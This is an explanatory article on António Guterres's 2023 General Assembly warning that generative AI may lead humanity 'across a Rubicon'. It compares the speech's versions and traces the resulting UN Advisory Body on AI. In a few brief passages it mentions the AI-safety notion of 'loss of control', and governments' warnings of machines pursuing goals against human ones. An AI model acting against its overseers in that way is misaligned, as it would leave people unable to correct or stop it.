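# António Guterres's 2023 warning that generative AI may lead us "across a Rubicon"

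## The speech of 19 September 2023 and the place of AI in it

On 19 September 2023 António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave his annual speech to the UN General Assembly in New York. He said that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, as ChatGPT does, held much promise but might also take the world across "a Rubicon", into more danger than people could control. The Rubicon is a river in northern Italy. Julius Caesar started a civil war by leading his army across it in 49 BC, and "crossing the Rubicon" now means taking a step that cannot be undone. Guterres spoke the sentence in Spanish, and English versions differ. He then promised a group of expert advisers, the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, and called for a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology.

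The Secretary-General can follow such a warning by making proposals, calling meetings and appointing advisers, but he cannot bind a state to anything. He heads the UN's staff and reports to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. The UN Charter also lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for peace and security. *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), an earlier speech by Guterres, gives examples of these powers and their limits. He had announced an advisory board on mediation the week before, and he planned to convene the heads of national counter-terrorism agencies the next year. But he had needed the Assembly's approval for a new UN Office on Counter-Terrorism, and he thanked the members for granting it.

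The same limits apply to the passage on AI in the delivered text of 2023, which the UN published as *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly* (2023). Guterres would appoint the Advisory Body himself, that month. For a new international agency for AI, however, he said the UN stood ready to host discussions, "depending on the decisions of Member States". Member states would also decide on the Compact, at the UN's Summit of the Future, planned for September 2024.

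Guterres's audience had come for the general debate, a yearly series of speeches in which presidents, prime ministers and ministers speak for their countries. Speakers deliver prepared statements and do not vote on anything, so governments are free to raise whatever they think important. Guterres spoke before the debate formally began. The United Nations' verbatim record, *General Assembly Seventy-eighth session, 4th plenary meeting* (2023), records that the Assembly's president, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, opened the meeting at 9.05 a.m. with agenda item 110, the Secretary-General's annual report. Guterres introduced the report, and Francis thanked him before opening item 8, the general debate. Under the agenda, therefore, Guterres was not one of the debate's speakers. *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), published by Digital Watch, an observatory run by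 the diplomatic training organisation Diplo, nevertheless treats his speech as the opening of the debate, as does a photo caption on the UN's website.

### From the Derna flood to the Rubicon

Guterres began with the flood that had struck Derna, Libya, nine days earlier. Dams above the city had burst after a hundred times the usual monthly rain fell in a day, and thousands of people had died. He blamed war and neglect as well as the climate, and presented Derna as a symbol of a world that could not deal with its problems. He then argued that the Security Council and the Bretton Woods system (the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund) still reflected the world of 1945, when many of the countries in the hall were colonies. He said the choice was "reform or rupture".

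He then spoke at length about war, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine as "Exhibit A" and Sudan, Haiti, Myanmar and the Middle East among the other cases. Next he asked for debt relief and 500 billion dollars a year for poorer countries' development. The part on climate is the most detailed, with dates for ending coal use (2030 in the rich countries of the OECD, 2040 elsewhere), a demand to end fossil fuel subsidies and a call for a price on carbon. He switched to French for women's rights and human rights in general, and to Spanish for new technologies. He returned to English for his proposals on governing those technologies, and closed with a success story, the UN-led operation that had emptied a decaying oil tanker off Yemen the month before.

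Nine sentences in the speech mention AI. In the first, early on, Guterres fears a "Great Fracture" between economic blocs and lists "diverging strategies on technology and artificial intelligence" among its features. In the second, at the end of the section on war, he asks for new rules for emerging threats and mentions AI together with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Five more, including the Rubicon sentence, are close together in the Spanish passage. In the other four, Guterres says that few leaders had spoken of AI in 2017, that everyone is now talking about it, that even some developers of generative AI want more regulation, and that AI is spreading and amplifying hate speech, disinformation and conspiracy theories. The last two, in English, are about the idea of a global entity for AI and the appointment of the Advisory Body.

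The Spanish passage takes up two paragraphs of a speech that fills most of five pages in the verbatim record. Its first sentence gives its subject as the looming threats that new technologies pose to human rights, and the Rubicon sentence comes directly after. Guterres does not explain what crossing the Rubicon would lead to. Within a few lines he turns to dangers that are "already here": the digital divide, online hate, surveillance and the mass collection of personal data. He gives no example in the passage of a machine escaping human control and does not mention human extinction there.

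Near the start of the speech, before the passage on technology, Guterres says that the world faces "existential threats – from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies". He does not name AI there, but it is surely among the technologies he had in mind, so a reader may fairly say that he counted AI, or technologies like it, among threats to humanity's existence. The Rubicon sentence by itself is harder to read that way, because its context is human rights and its examples are present-day abuses. Guterres also ranked another danger above AI, telling the Assembly that the overheating planet was the "most immediate threat to our future".

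### Why AI was in the speech at all

Events in the ten months before the speech explain much of the attention to AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of technology executives and scientists, including OpenAI's chief executive, signed a public warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", according to the Associated Press's report on the Assembly. On 18 July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic, told the Council that the technology could threaten international peace because it was unpredictable and open to misuse.

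Guterres spoke in that debate too, and supported the idea of a UN body for AI. In his remarks, which the United Nations published, he explained more carefully than in the September speech why AI is hard to control. He said that powerful models were already available to the public, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could travel anywhere in the world and leave very little trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. These points help explain the phrase about danger beyond control, though he did not repeat them in September.

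He had also been talking about AI for longer than most politicians. In June 2017, a few months into the job, he sent *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017), in which he mentioned his background in engineering and described advances "moving at warp speed". He gave the Assembly speech that he recalled in 2023 on 19 September 2017, exactly six years earlier. The sixth of the seven threats and tests it covered was the dark side of innovation. Speaking French, Guterres said AI could spur development and greatly improve living conditions, but could also upset labour markets and even the fabric of society. He warned that advances such as AI and genetic engineering could do incalculable damage if people handled them irresponsibly. Switching to Spanish, he said that governments and international organisations were not ready and that traditional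 forms of regulation no longer worked. He offered the UN as a forum where states, companies, academics and civil society could discuss what to do.

The 2017 speech thus already followed the pattern of the 2023 one: the promise and the danger, the failure of existing rules, the offer of a UN forum, and even the switch into Spanish. In 2017, though, the harms he described were chiefly economic and social, and his remedy did not yet include a named group of experts or a proposed agreement. In September 2018 he again told the Assembly of both the benefits and the dangers of AI. Digital Watch's *References to digital policy made by the UN Secretary General* (2021) quotes him on its uses in translation and medical diagnosis, and on a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation that he had set up that July. In the same speech he called the weaponization of AI a growing concern, and the prospect of machines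 with the power to take human life morally repugnant.

### How many leaders mentioned AI

Guterres told the Assembly in 2023 that when he mentioned AI in 2017, only two other leaders had used the term. AP reports that three speakers brought up AI in the 2017 general debate. The two counts agree if AP included Guterres, but AP does not say whether it did. If it followed the agenda and left him out, there were three other speakers and his count was one too low. AP more likely included him, since journalists usually treat his speech as part of the debate. But then AP may have taken his number and added one, in which case its figure would not independently confirm his.

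One of the others was probably Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister. His *National Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Singapore*, delivered on 23 September 2017, mentioned AI once, in a list of challenges that the UN would have to face, among them economic disruption from digital technologies, "including artificial intelligence". Neither Guterres nor AP gave names, and it is not clear who the second was, if there was exactly one more. Finding out would take a search of the whole debate in every language its speakers used. In his *Closing of the General Debate*, Miroslav Lajčák, the Assembly's president that year, put the total at 196 statements and said that every member state and observer had spoken. The 193 members and three observers (the Holy See, Palestine and the European Union) account for all 196, so the official total follows the agenda and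 excludes the Secretary-General.

Guterres's claim that few other leaders mentioned AI in 2017 looks sound, whether the right number is two, three or a few more. Digital Watch's *United Nations General Assembly* (2017), a survey made at the time, lists the benefits of new technologies, cybercrime and violent extremism as the main digital themes of that year's debate. AI appears there in the extract from Guterres's own speech. Later writers have been careless with the figure. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports "only two mentions in 2017", although Guterres was referring to two leaders besides himself.

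The published counts for 2023 are further apart. AP found that more than 20 speakers had raised AI, while Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* gives Diplo's count as 39 speeches. Timing probably explains part of the gap. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI is on the world's mind* (2023), a printing of the AP story, is dated 26 September, the last day of the debate, so AP must have counted before every speaker had finished. Diplo published its figure afterwards. "More than 20" is also a minimum, and AP described its speakers as representing countries, whereas Diplo's total for digital subjects in general includes the Secretary-General, the Holy See and the European Union.

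The two also disagreed about what counts as talking about AI. Digital Watch listed about forty speakers under the AI themes they raised, and some, such as Ukraine and Costa Rica, are there only for remarks on autonomous or AI-driven weapons. AP named Namibia, East Timor and Lesotho among the countries that raised AI, but none of them is on Digital Watch's list. Digital Watch put Lesotho's worries about privacy and safety, which AP took to be about AI, under human rights. AP's total is therefore not just an earlier and shorter version of Diplo's. There is also some uncertainty in Diplo's analysis, because an AI system produced the first version and human experts then refined it.

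Mentions of AI did rise, and most of the increase seems to have come in a single year. According to Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78*, only a few countries, such as the Philippines and Rwanda, had mentioned AI in 2022. The jump came after ChatGPT, though Guterres's comparison with 2017 can suggest that concern had been growing for six years.

Some of the leaders who spoke after him were blunter. Israel warned that self-taught machines might one day control people, and Britain warned that the most advanced systems could come to pursue aims that conflicted with human ones. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of excerpts, describes these two countries as advocates of serious global action and Malta as completely dismissive. Digital Watch, however, classified the same Maltese speech under existential threats because of a line about society seeming to have lost control.

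Still, not everyone was talking about AI. By Diplo's count, all digital subjects together made up 2.51 per cent of the language of the 2023 speeches. The UN's communications department ran its own computer analysis of that session, covering 178 leaders and ministers. UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* reported that the concerns they shared were climate, development and peace.

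## What he said: the sentence in the UN records

Guterres said the Rubicon sentence in Spanish. It appears in Spanish in the text his office labelled "Trilingual, as delivered", and the United Nations' verbatim record has the note "spoke in Spanish" at the start of the passage. He had planned the change of language, as the script for the day, the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2023), already has the passage in Spanish, in exactly the same words. In a fairly literal English translation, he said that generative AI was very promising, but that it might also lead us to cross the Rubicon and to a greater danger than we can control.

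The familiar English quotation comes from the all-English text, which his office published below the delivered text on the same web page. Journalists got the same wording in a press release, Guterres's *World Needs 'Statesmanship, Not Gamesmanship and Gridlock', Secretary-General Tells General Assembly*, which does not mention that he spoke three languages. The United Nations also published a French version, *Allocution prononcée devant l'Assemblée générale* (2023), and an Arabic edition of the official record, *الجمعية العامة، الدورة الثامنة والسبعون، الجلسة العامة 4* (2023).

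| Version | Key words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres's delivered text | "llevarnos a cruzar el Rubicón y a un peligro mayor del que podemos controlar" | The Spanish he spoke, as his office published it |
| Guterres's all-English text | "lead us across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control" | English version from his office |
| Guterres's press release | Same as the all-English text | For the media; marked "Not an official record" |
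| United Nations' verbatim record, English edition | "lead us to cross a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control" | Official record; translation of this passage |
| United Nations' French version | "franchir le Rubicon … des dangers face auxquels nous serions démunis" | Marked as a translation; only the speech as delivered is authoritative |
| United Nations' Arabic edition of the record | "نقطة اللاعودة" (point of no return) | Official record; translation of this passage |

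The French version differs most in tone. It mentions the technology's promise only in an aside ("quoique riche de promesses"), uses "risque de" as the verb, and says we would be "démunis" (defenceless or without resources) against the dangers. That is a little stronger than being unable to control them, since people can sometimes protect themselves from things they do not control. The Arabic translators left out the Rubicon and wrote of a point of no return and dangers we cannot control.

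### How reliable the Spanish wording is

Someone evidently compared the script with the speech to produce the delivered text. At the podium, Guterres added a demand that the G20 countries "stop new coal" and a remark that Europe at the start of the twentieth century "was truly multipolar", and his staff included both in the delivered text. They also put a few scripted words in square brackets, including "special" in "special responsibility", where the verbatim record has "social".

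All of these changes are in the English parts. The French and Spanish passages match the script. Guterres may have read them exactly as written, or his staff may have checked only the English. The first explanation seems more likely for a short passage in a formal speech, but only the Spanish audio could settle the question.

The Spanish edition of the meeting record is a second written source for the Spanish. The UN library's catalogue entry for the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2023), lists the record in six languages, including Spanish. According to a standard note on the UN's Spanish records, such as that of the same afternoon's meeting, the United Nations' *Asamblea General, Septuagésimo octavo período de sesiones, 5ª sesión plenaria* (2023), speeches given in Spanish appear word for word and all others in translation. So the Spanish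 edition is the official original for this one sentence. According to the equivalent note in the English edition, delegations should submit corrections "to the original languages only". Any dispute about what Guterres said would therefore have to be checked against the Spanish.

### Which language came first

All the English versions translate what he said, but the English may still have been written before the Spanish. The UN's website for the general debate also has an English edition of the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2023). It lacks the remarks he added at the podium, so it must follow the script, and its Rubicon sentence matches the one in the all-English text. The French version is headed "Traduction", while the English one has no such label.

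The wording also suggests that the passage was drafted in English. The English version opens with "looming threats" to human rights, and a few lines later Guterres says that many of the dangers "are not looming". In Spanish the threats are "inminentes" and the dangers are not "en el horizonte", so the repetition is missing. A good translator working from Spanish could have added it, but speechwriters probably drafted the passage in English and had it translated for him to read. If so, they wrote "across a Rubicon", and Guterres read the Assembly a translation, "cruzar el Rubicón".

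The verbatim record looks like a revision of the office's all-English text, brought closer to the Spanish. Most of the passage is the same in both English versions, including "inflaming inequalities". But "across a Rubicon" has become "to cross a Rubicon", as in "cruzar". The dangers are now "already here" ("ya están aquí") instead of just "here", and the abuses are "large-scale" ("a gran escala") instead of "on a mass scale". The word "even", which has no equivalent in the Spanish, is missing from the sentence about the two other leaders of 2017. The revision also explains why the official English is slightly awkward. "Lead us to cross a Rubicon and into more danger" joins a verb to a preposition, whereas the Spanish uses "a" for both halves and reads smoothly.

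The revisers kept "a", the one word they might have changed. Spanish and French both need a definite article before the name of a river, so readers of "el Rubicón" cannot tell whether Guterres meant a unique threshold or one of several. English allows either article, and "a Rubicon" means a point of no return, of which there could be others.

### Two newspaper versions

The Washington Times (2023) published the sentence the same day but dropped its second "and", so that AI may lead us "across a Rubicon into more danger than we can control". It also has Guterres saying that many dangers are "not looming on the horizon". The Spanish mentions a horizon in that sentence, but none of the UN's English texts do. The reporter may well have been following the live interpreter, who would have had the English text while listening to the Spanish. The newspaper also has a compact "within governments"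 where every UN text has "between" or "among" them. Guterres said that part in English, so this looks like a mishearing, which supports the idea that the reporter was working by ear. This is an inference, and a weaker explanation is that a reporter typing fast could have added "looming on the horizon" unprompted, since it is a stock phrase in English.

The other, smaller alteration is "across the Rubicon", in Massoud's (2023) article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, *Antonio Guterres calls for reform of UN Security Council and global institutions*. This wording is closer to the Spanish, but the article was probably not based on the Spanish, or on the audio at all, because its quotation of the sentence about the G20 countries' addiction to fossil fuels leaves out "stop new coal", which Guterres added as he spoke. The most likely source is the English script, with "the" added by mistake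 in copying. Neither newspaper reported that he had said the sentence in Spanish.

These faults are minor, and neither reverses the meaning. But the missing "and" affects whether readers take Guterres to be talking about one event or two.

### What the sentence claims

The Rubicon was the legal boundary between the province Caesar governed and Italy proper. A governor who led his army across it was in open revolt against the state. Suetonius, a Roman biographer writing more than 150 years later, portrays Caesar as knowing that the crossing would be irreversible. In his account, Caesar stops at the river and tells his companions that they can still turn back, but that once they cross the little bridge they will have to settle everything by fighting.

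The idea of an irreversible step applies easily to AI, and it is the part of the image that the Arabic translators kept. The idea of a knowing choice is harder to find in Guterres's sentence, where generative AI leads "us" and no government or company decides anything. He also does not describe the boundary, so it is unclear how anyone would recognise it. One could argue that leaders who have heard the warning can no longer say they crossed unknowingly. That is a reasonable explanation of why a politician would choose this image, but Guterres does not state it.

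He is also careful about likelihood, asserting the promise outright but saying only that the danger "may" follow. The Spanish "puede" covers both "may" and "can", and neither gives a probability. Someone could honestly have said the sentence whether they thought the chance was one in a hundred or one in two.

"Us" most naturally means humanity, as it does when he says elsewhere in the speech that nuclear threats "put us all at risk". The sentence uses the same pronoun for those who cannot control the danger, but that "we" may be a narrower group. Most people have no control over AI now. The governments he was addressing and the companies that build the systems might have some, and he ends the passage by saying that both are far from finding solutions.

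Whether crossing the river and meeting the uncontrollable danger are one event or two depends partly on the version. The Spanish has two destinations, each with its own "a": AI may take us to a crossing and to a greater danger. The all-English text reads more like a single movement across the river and into danger, and in The Washington Times, which omits the "and", the danger is simply what lies on the other side. The difference has some practical importance. If there are two events, people might take an irreversible step, such as releasing a powerful model for anyone to copy, and still have time to prepare for the results. If there is only one, control fails at the point of no return, so any preparation has to come earlier. The Spanish leans towards two events, but not strongly enough to base an argument on it.

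Researchers in AI safety use "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. Guterres's claim is broader. He warned of a danger that may exceed our control, which could happen even if every machine obeyed its user, for example if too many people had the means to do harm. The reasons he had given the Security Council in July, chiefly that the technology spreads easily and leaves little trace, fit this broader meaning at least as well. People who cite the sentence as a warning about runaway AI are choosing one of its possible meanings.

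Guterres doesn't mention extinction or give a mechanism or a date, so his sentence is almost impossible to test. No event could prove it wrong, because "may" is consistent with any outcome. It would also be hard to show that it had come true, because nobody knows what the crossing would look like. This is normal for a political warning, but it limits how much credit anyone can later give the sentence as a prediction.

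At a press briefing three months earlier, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres said that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat as grave as nuclear war. He said the world must take such warnings seriously, but did not make the claim himself. In September he spoke for himself, but more vaguely. He may have wanted wording that governments with very different views of AI could all accept, but that is a guess.

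He turns next to the present dangers of digital technology in general, not just generative AI. They are therefore not quite early signs of the larger danger in the Rubicon sentence, though it is easy to hear them that way. He names AI in only one of them, the spread of hate speech and disinformation on social media, and platforms were using AI to choose what people see well before ChatGPT. Unequal access to the internet and the harvesting of personal data also predate ChatGPT.

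The examples work better as a precedent. Governments and companies had years to deal with those earlier technologies and, by his account, had failed, which is some reason to doubt that they would manage a more powerful one. Guterres may also have been correcting a debate that focused too much on future dangers and too little on people already being harmed. The "but" that introduces the point supports this second reading, while his closing complaint about companies and governments supports the first. He probably meant both to some degree. He says "many" of the dangers are here, which allows for others that are still to come, presumably including the crossing of the Rubicon.

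### How to quote and cite it

For academic or legal work, it is safest to quote the Spanish from the delivered text and add a translation. Writers who need an official English source can cite "to cross a Rubicon" from the verbatim record, A/78/PV.4, page 5, and mention that the record marks the passage as spoken in Spanish. The better-known "across a Rubicon" is also usable if it is attributed to the English text from the Secretary-General's office and not to the verbatim record, which has different wording. The press release is a poor choice for either purpose because it is labelled as not an official record.

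In ordinary journalism, one clause is enough: Guterres, speaking in Spanish, said that generative AI may "lead us across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control", in his office's English version. The quotation should keep "may", and also "generative", because he was talking about one kind of AI. To be fair, it should also include the first half of the sentence, where he says the technology holds much promise.

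## How the warning was used to introduce the Advisory Body

In the speech, Guterres used the Rubicon sentence to open the argument for his proposals. He moved from the future danger to the harms already present, which he said companies and governments had failed to solve. He called for new forms of governance, with advice from both the people who build AI and those who monitor its abuses. He then turned to the Compact, the idea of a global entity for AI, the Advisory Body and finally the Summit of the Future.

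Guterres returned to English as he began his proposals, with the line "We must move fast and mend things", a play on Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things". The joke would not have worked in Spanish, but he changed language elsewhere in the speech too, so the switch probably has no special meaning. Still, anyone who followed only the English parts would have heard about the Advisory Body but not the Rubicon warning.

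### Whether the warning supports the remedy

An advisory group can tell governments what experts think, but it cannot inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model. If the danger is as great as Guterres suggested, the Advisory Body alone would not reduce it. He did not claim that it would, since the body was to "help advance the search for concrete governance solutions". A search makes sense if the main obstacle is that nobody knows what to do.

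In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) spoke of "a huge skills gap around AI" in governments. A month earlier, he had told reporters that states and international organisations struggled to compete with the technology platforms in scientific and technical knowledge. Ministers who cannot judge what a model can do will have trouble regulating it, and independent experts could help them.

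But at the same June briefing, he also blamed much of the hate and falsehood online on a business model that puts engagement ahead of privacy, truth and human rights, and he added that some governments do not fully respect those rights either. Advice does not remove this obstacle, because a company may fully understand a harm it profits from. The present harms were his best evidence that existing governance had failed, but they are also evidence that better information would not be enough.

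In July, Guterres had presented the body "as a first step", and the warning makes a better case for it in that role. If a change cannot be undone, it makes sense to start work before anyone has a full answer. Guterres could appoint advisers himself, but the rest of his plan depended on member states, and the summit was a year away.

### A plan from 2020

Guterres had wanted an advisory body on AI since 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* reported the plan when he launched his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a programme for UN work on digital technology. The members would come from states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. The United Nations' *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the Roadmap's AI proposals, lists tasks for the body such as helping countries to develop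 and use AI and including people left out of global discussions. The original case for the body was therefore largely about who takes part in AI and its governance, and the argument about uncontrollable danger came later.

The idea returned in the spring of 2023, in a policy brief on the Compact that the United Nations published for Guterres. A passage on AI that resembles the Rubicon sentence warned that autonomous weapons with no human accountability "may lead us into uncharted waters", and that the potential for "global harms that we cannot mitigate is alarming". The brief asked member states to set up an advisory body that would meet regularly, and to consider a fund for research on existential risks from AI.

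By 12 June, Guterres had decided to create the body himself, right after a UN development summit in September. *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (2023), an AP story printed in the Jamaica Observer, reported the plan that day. He was already pairing it with a warning about control, telling the same briefing that the world must keep AI from becoming "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He was more specific than he would be in September, identifying the central problem as the possible removal of human agency. On 18 July he told the Security Council that he was convening the body and that it would report on options for global governance by the end of the year.

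The UN publicly sought members for the Advisory Body in August. Its email of 9 August, which Moreira forwarded to an internet rights mailing list in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body* (2023), gave people until 31 August to nominate experts or themselves. Civil society groups objected to the short deadline and the lack of information about how the UN would choose members in a letter to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Nominations had been closed for nearly three weeks when Guterres addressed the General Assembly. His speech brought the project a much larger audience and the Rubicon sentence gave it a dramatic justification, but the project did not depend on either.

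In the spring, the policy brief had proposed a body that member states would create and that would meet regularly. Guterres instead appointed his own body, and the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives its term as twelve months. This was faster, but it gave governments less of a stake in the advice.

### The agency he did not ask for

His public support for a new international agency weakened over the summer. In June he said he would be "favourable to the idea" of one inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but stressed that only member states could create it. In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity that would help govern AI and run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". In September he said only that some "have called for consideration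 of a new global entity on AI".

Guterres had scaled back almost every part of the proposal. He reported the calls for an entity without welcoming them, and they were now for its "consideration" rather than its creation. The entity was to be "global" rather than part of the UN. Its job was to provide "a source of information and expertise for Member States", and he did not mention monitoring. He gave no reason. He may have found governments reluctant, or not wanted to prejudge the work of the experts he was about to appoint, or both.

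He named the same three models in July and September, and they would do very different things:

- The IAEA, which dates from 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Guterres said in June that he liked its combination of expert knowledge and some regulatory functions, "even if limited".
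- The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards for air travel, which governments then apply through their own laws. An AI equivalent might write shared rules for testing models, but it would rely on states to enforce them.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments. It does not regulate anyone.

The entity Guterres described in September most resembles the climate panel. The IAEA is the only one of the three that comes close to checking for a hidden danger, but it would be hard to copy because, as he had said in July, AI tools are much harder to trace than nuclear material. The Reuters story in The New Arab mentions a partial answer from OpenAI, which had suggested that a body like the IAEA could track the use of computing power. Large data centres are easier to find than copies of a program, but tracking them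 would do little about models that people already have.

The Washington Times missed most of these distinctions. Its report of the speech opens by saying that world leaders should "quickly consider creating" an organisation like the IAEA, and calls this a key message from Guterres. But he told the Assembly that others had asked for an entity to be considered, listed the IAEA as one of three examples, and left the matter to member states. The newspaper quotes the three models correctly further down. The opening fairly describes what he had favoured in June, which the reporter may have had in mind, but it is wrong about the speech.

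### How governments and others responded

Several governments went further than Guterres had. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country would hold a forum to support the creation of an international AI organisation under the UN, and would work closely with the Advisory Body. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, promised resources for the technology envoy's work and offered to host the headquarters of a future AI agency. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said she supported the Secretary-General's actions and wanted a framework for regulation, but added that the climate crisis was taking attention away from AI.

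Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who had mentioned AI in the 2017 debate, quoted the Rubicon sentence in its familiar English wording. He said it was especially true of war, because weapons that use AI would leave leaders very little time to decide and so make accidental conflict more likely. Guterres had not given a concrete example like this. Balakrishnan then welcomed the Advisory Body, so he accepted both the warning and Guterres's response to it.

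Britain was separately planning a summit on AI safety for November. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Assembly that the summit would look at the most serious risks, including "losing control of the machines themselves". Guterres had said in June that the UN would support such a summit and not compete with it, though he thought "serious work" should come first. He attended the summit a week after launching the Advisory Body. Global Issues' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* quotes him as saying that the body's work would "embed AI governance into intergovernmental processes".

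AP reported three main doubts about the UN's role. The UN seeks consensus and often moves slowly. Its members are governments, while private companies are driving AI development. And Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, said that "even the conversation on governance has been led from the West", when the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they would get to use AI to develop.

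In response to the second point, Gill said governments can still "influence the direction that AI takes", both by regulating and by putting public money into research and training in places with few rich technology companies. Governments can do this, but that does not show what a UN advisory group would add. He largely agreed with the third point and said the discussion should go beyond "promise and peril" to include access to opportunity. The Rubicon sentence is itself a statement of promise and peril, so the official whose office would run the Advisory Body already wanted a broader discussion than the warning that had introduced it. AP quotes no direct reply from him about slowness, though it called the body's timetable "warp speed, by U.N. standards".

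AP also quoted three people who spoke well of the UN as a place to discuss AI: James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google; Ian Bremmer, the head of a political risk firm; and Omar Al-Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. A month later all three were members of the Advisory Body, and Manyika was one of its two chairs. AP's readers did not know that the three would soon be advising the UN, though the appointments do not make their opinions insincere.

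### Members and deadlines

Guterres had promised to appoint the body "this month", meaning September, but he announced it on 26 October. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people including Gill, although the United Nations' earlier *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* had given a maximum of 32. They served in a personal capacity, with a mandate to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired the body with Manyika.

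The list includes both builders and monitors, the combination described in the speech. Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Sony were members, along with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, who worked on AI accountability, and Nighat Dad, who ran a digital rights group in Pakistan. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, was also a member, as were academics from China and Russia.

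The UN counted members from 33 countries, which partly answers Tijani. However, it counted them by their own country, not their employer's. The executives from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, all American companies, appear under Zimbabwe, Albania and New Zealand. They may well have brought those countries' perspectives, but the list makes the body's ties to the American industry look weaker than they were.

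Guterres was much less dramatic at the launch than in September. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he spent more time on AI's benefits for development, and introduced the dangers with the words "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios". The dangers he described were damage to trust, social cohesion and democracy through malicious use. He also said the recommendations due by the end of the year would be "preliminary", a word he had not used in the Assembly.

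Guterres had promised recommendations by the end of 2023, and the body met that deadline only if its interim proposals count. It published them on 21 December, less than two months after its first meeting. The final report followed on 19 September 2024. Governments adopted the Compact three days later, so the finished advice came too late to help its negotiators much.

### What the body recommended

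The interim report set out five principles for new institutions and seven functions, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The principles included governing AI in the public interest and in line with international law. Most of the functions were cooperative, such as assessing where AI was heading and aligning safety standards. Two were tougher: monitoring risks and coordinating the response to emergencies, and developing binding rules on accountability. These two came closest to addressing a danger beyond control. The report did not settle who should carry out the functions, and Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* described an underlying choice between new institutions, existing UN bodies and "a kind of global scold".

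The final report, UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), chose light institutions. It made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI;
2. a policy dialogue at the UN twice a year;
3. an exchange for AI standards;
4. a network of training centres;
5. a global fund to help countries without the means to use AI;
6. a framework for data used in training AI;
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

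Of the three models from the speech, the climate panel had the most influence, and the report cites it as a precedent for the first recommendation. The standards exchange borrows a little from the aviation model, but it would keep a register of standards and identify gaps and could not set rules for everyone. The body decided against recommending an agency for the time being. It said that the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

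The report also quantified the complaint about Western leadership. It examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The 118 figure is the better evidence, since most of those countries are developing ones. The first figure is less telling because one of the initiatives is a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven.

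The body did not take up Guterres's language of danger. After hearing from people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared extinction, the members wrote that they did not know which future was more likely and would concentrate on the near term. They came closest to his warning when they wrote that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". That resembles "more danger than we can control", but it describes a present gap in knowledge and does not mention a point of no return. The report represents a majority view of the members, and the need for wording that both Tallinn and the company executives could broadly accept may explain some of the restraint.

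A survey for the report gave the Advisory Body another reason to focus elsewhere. In May 2024 the envoy's office asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries how concerned they were that various harms would become much more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Of these, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75 per cent about states' use of AI in war. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended actions by AI systems, including loss of human control. Because the question covered only 18 months, someone who expected a disaster in ten years could still have answered that they were not concerned. The invitations also went largely to people in the networks of the envoy's office and the Advisory Body, so the results may not represent experts in general.

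The final report does accept that the UN may need stronger functions, such as verification, enforcement and emergency response, "if or when risks become more acute". This is practical when governments do not want to pay for an agency, but it fits poorly with Guterres's Rubicon warning, because institutions that grow only after the danger becomes acute may come too late. The report's main historical examples, limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, also came after the weapons had been developed.

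## What became of the proposals and the warning by 2026

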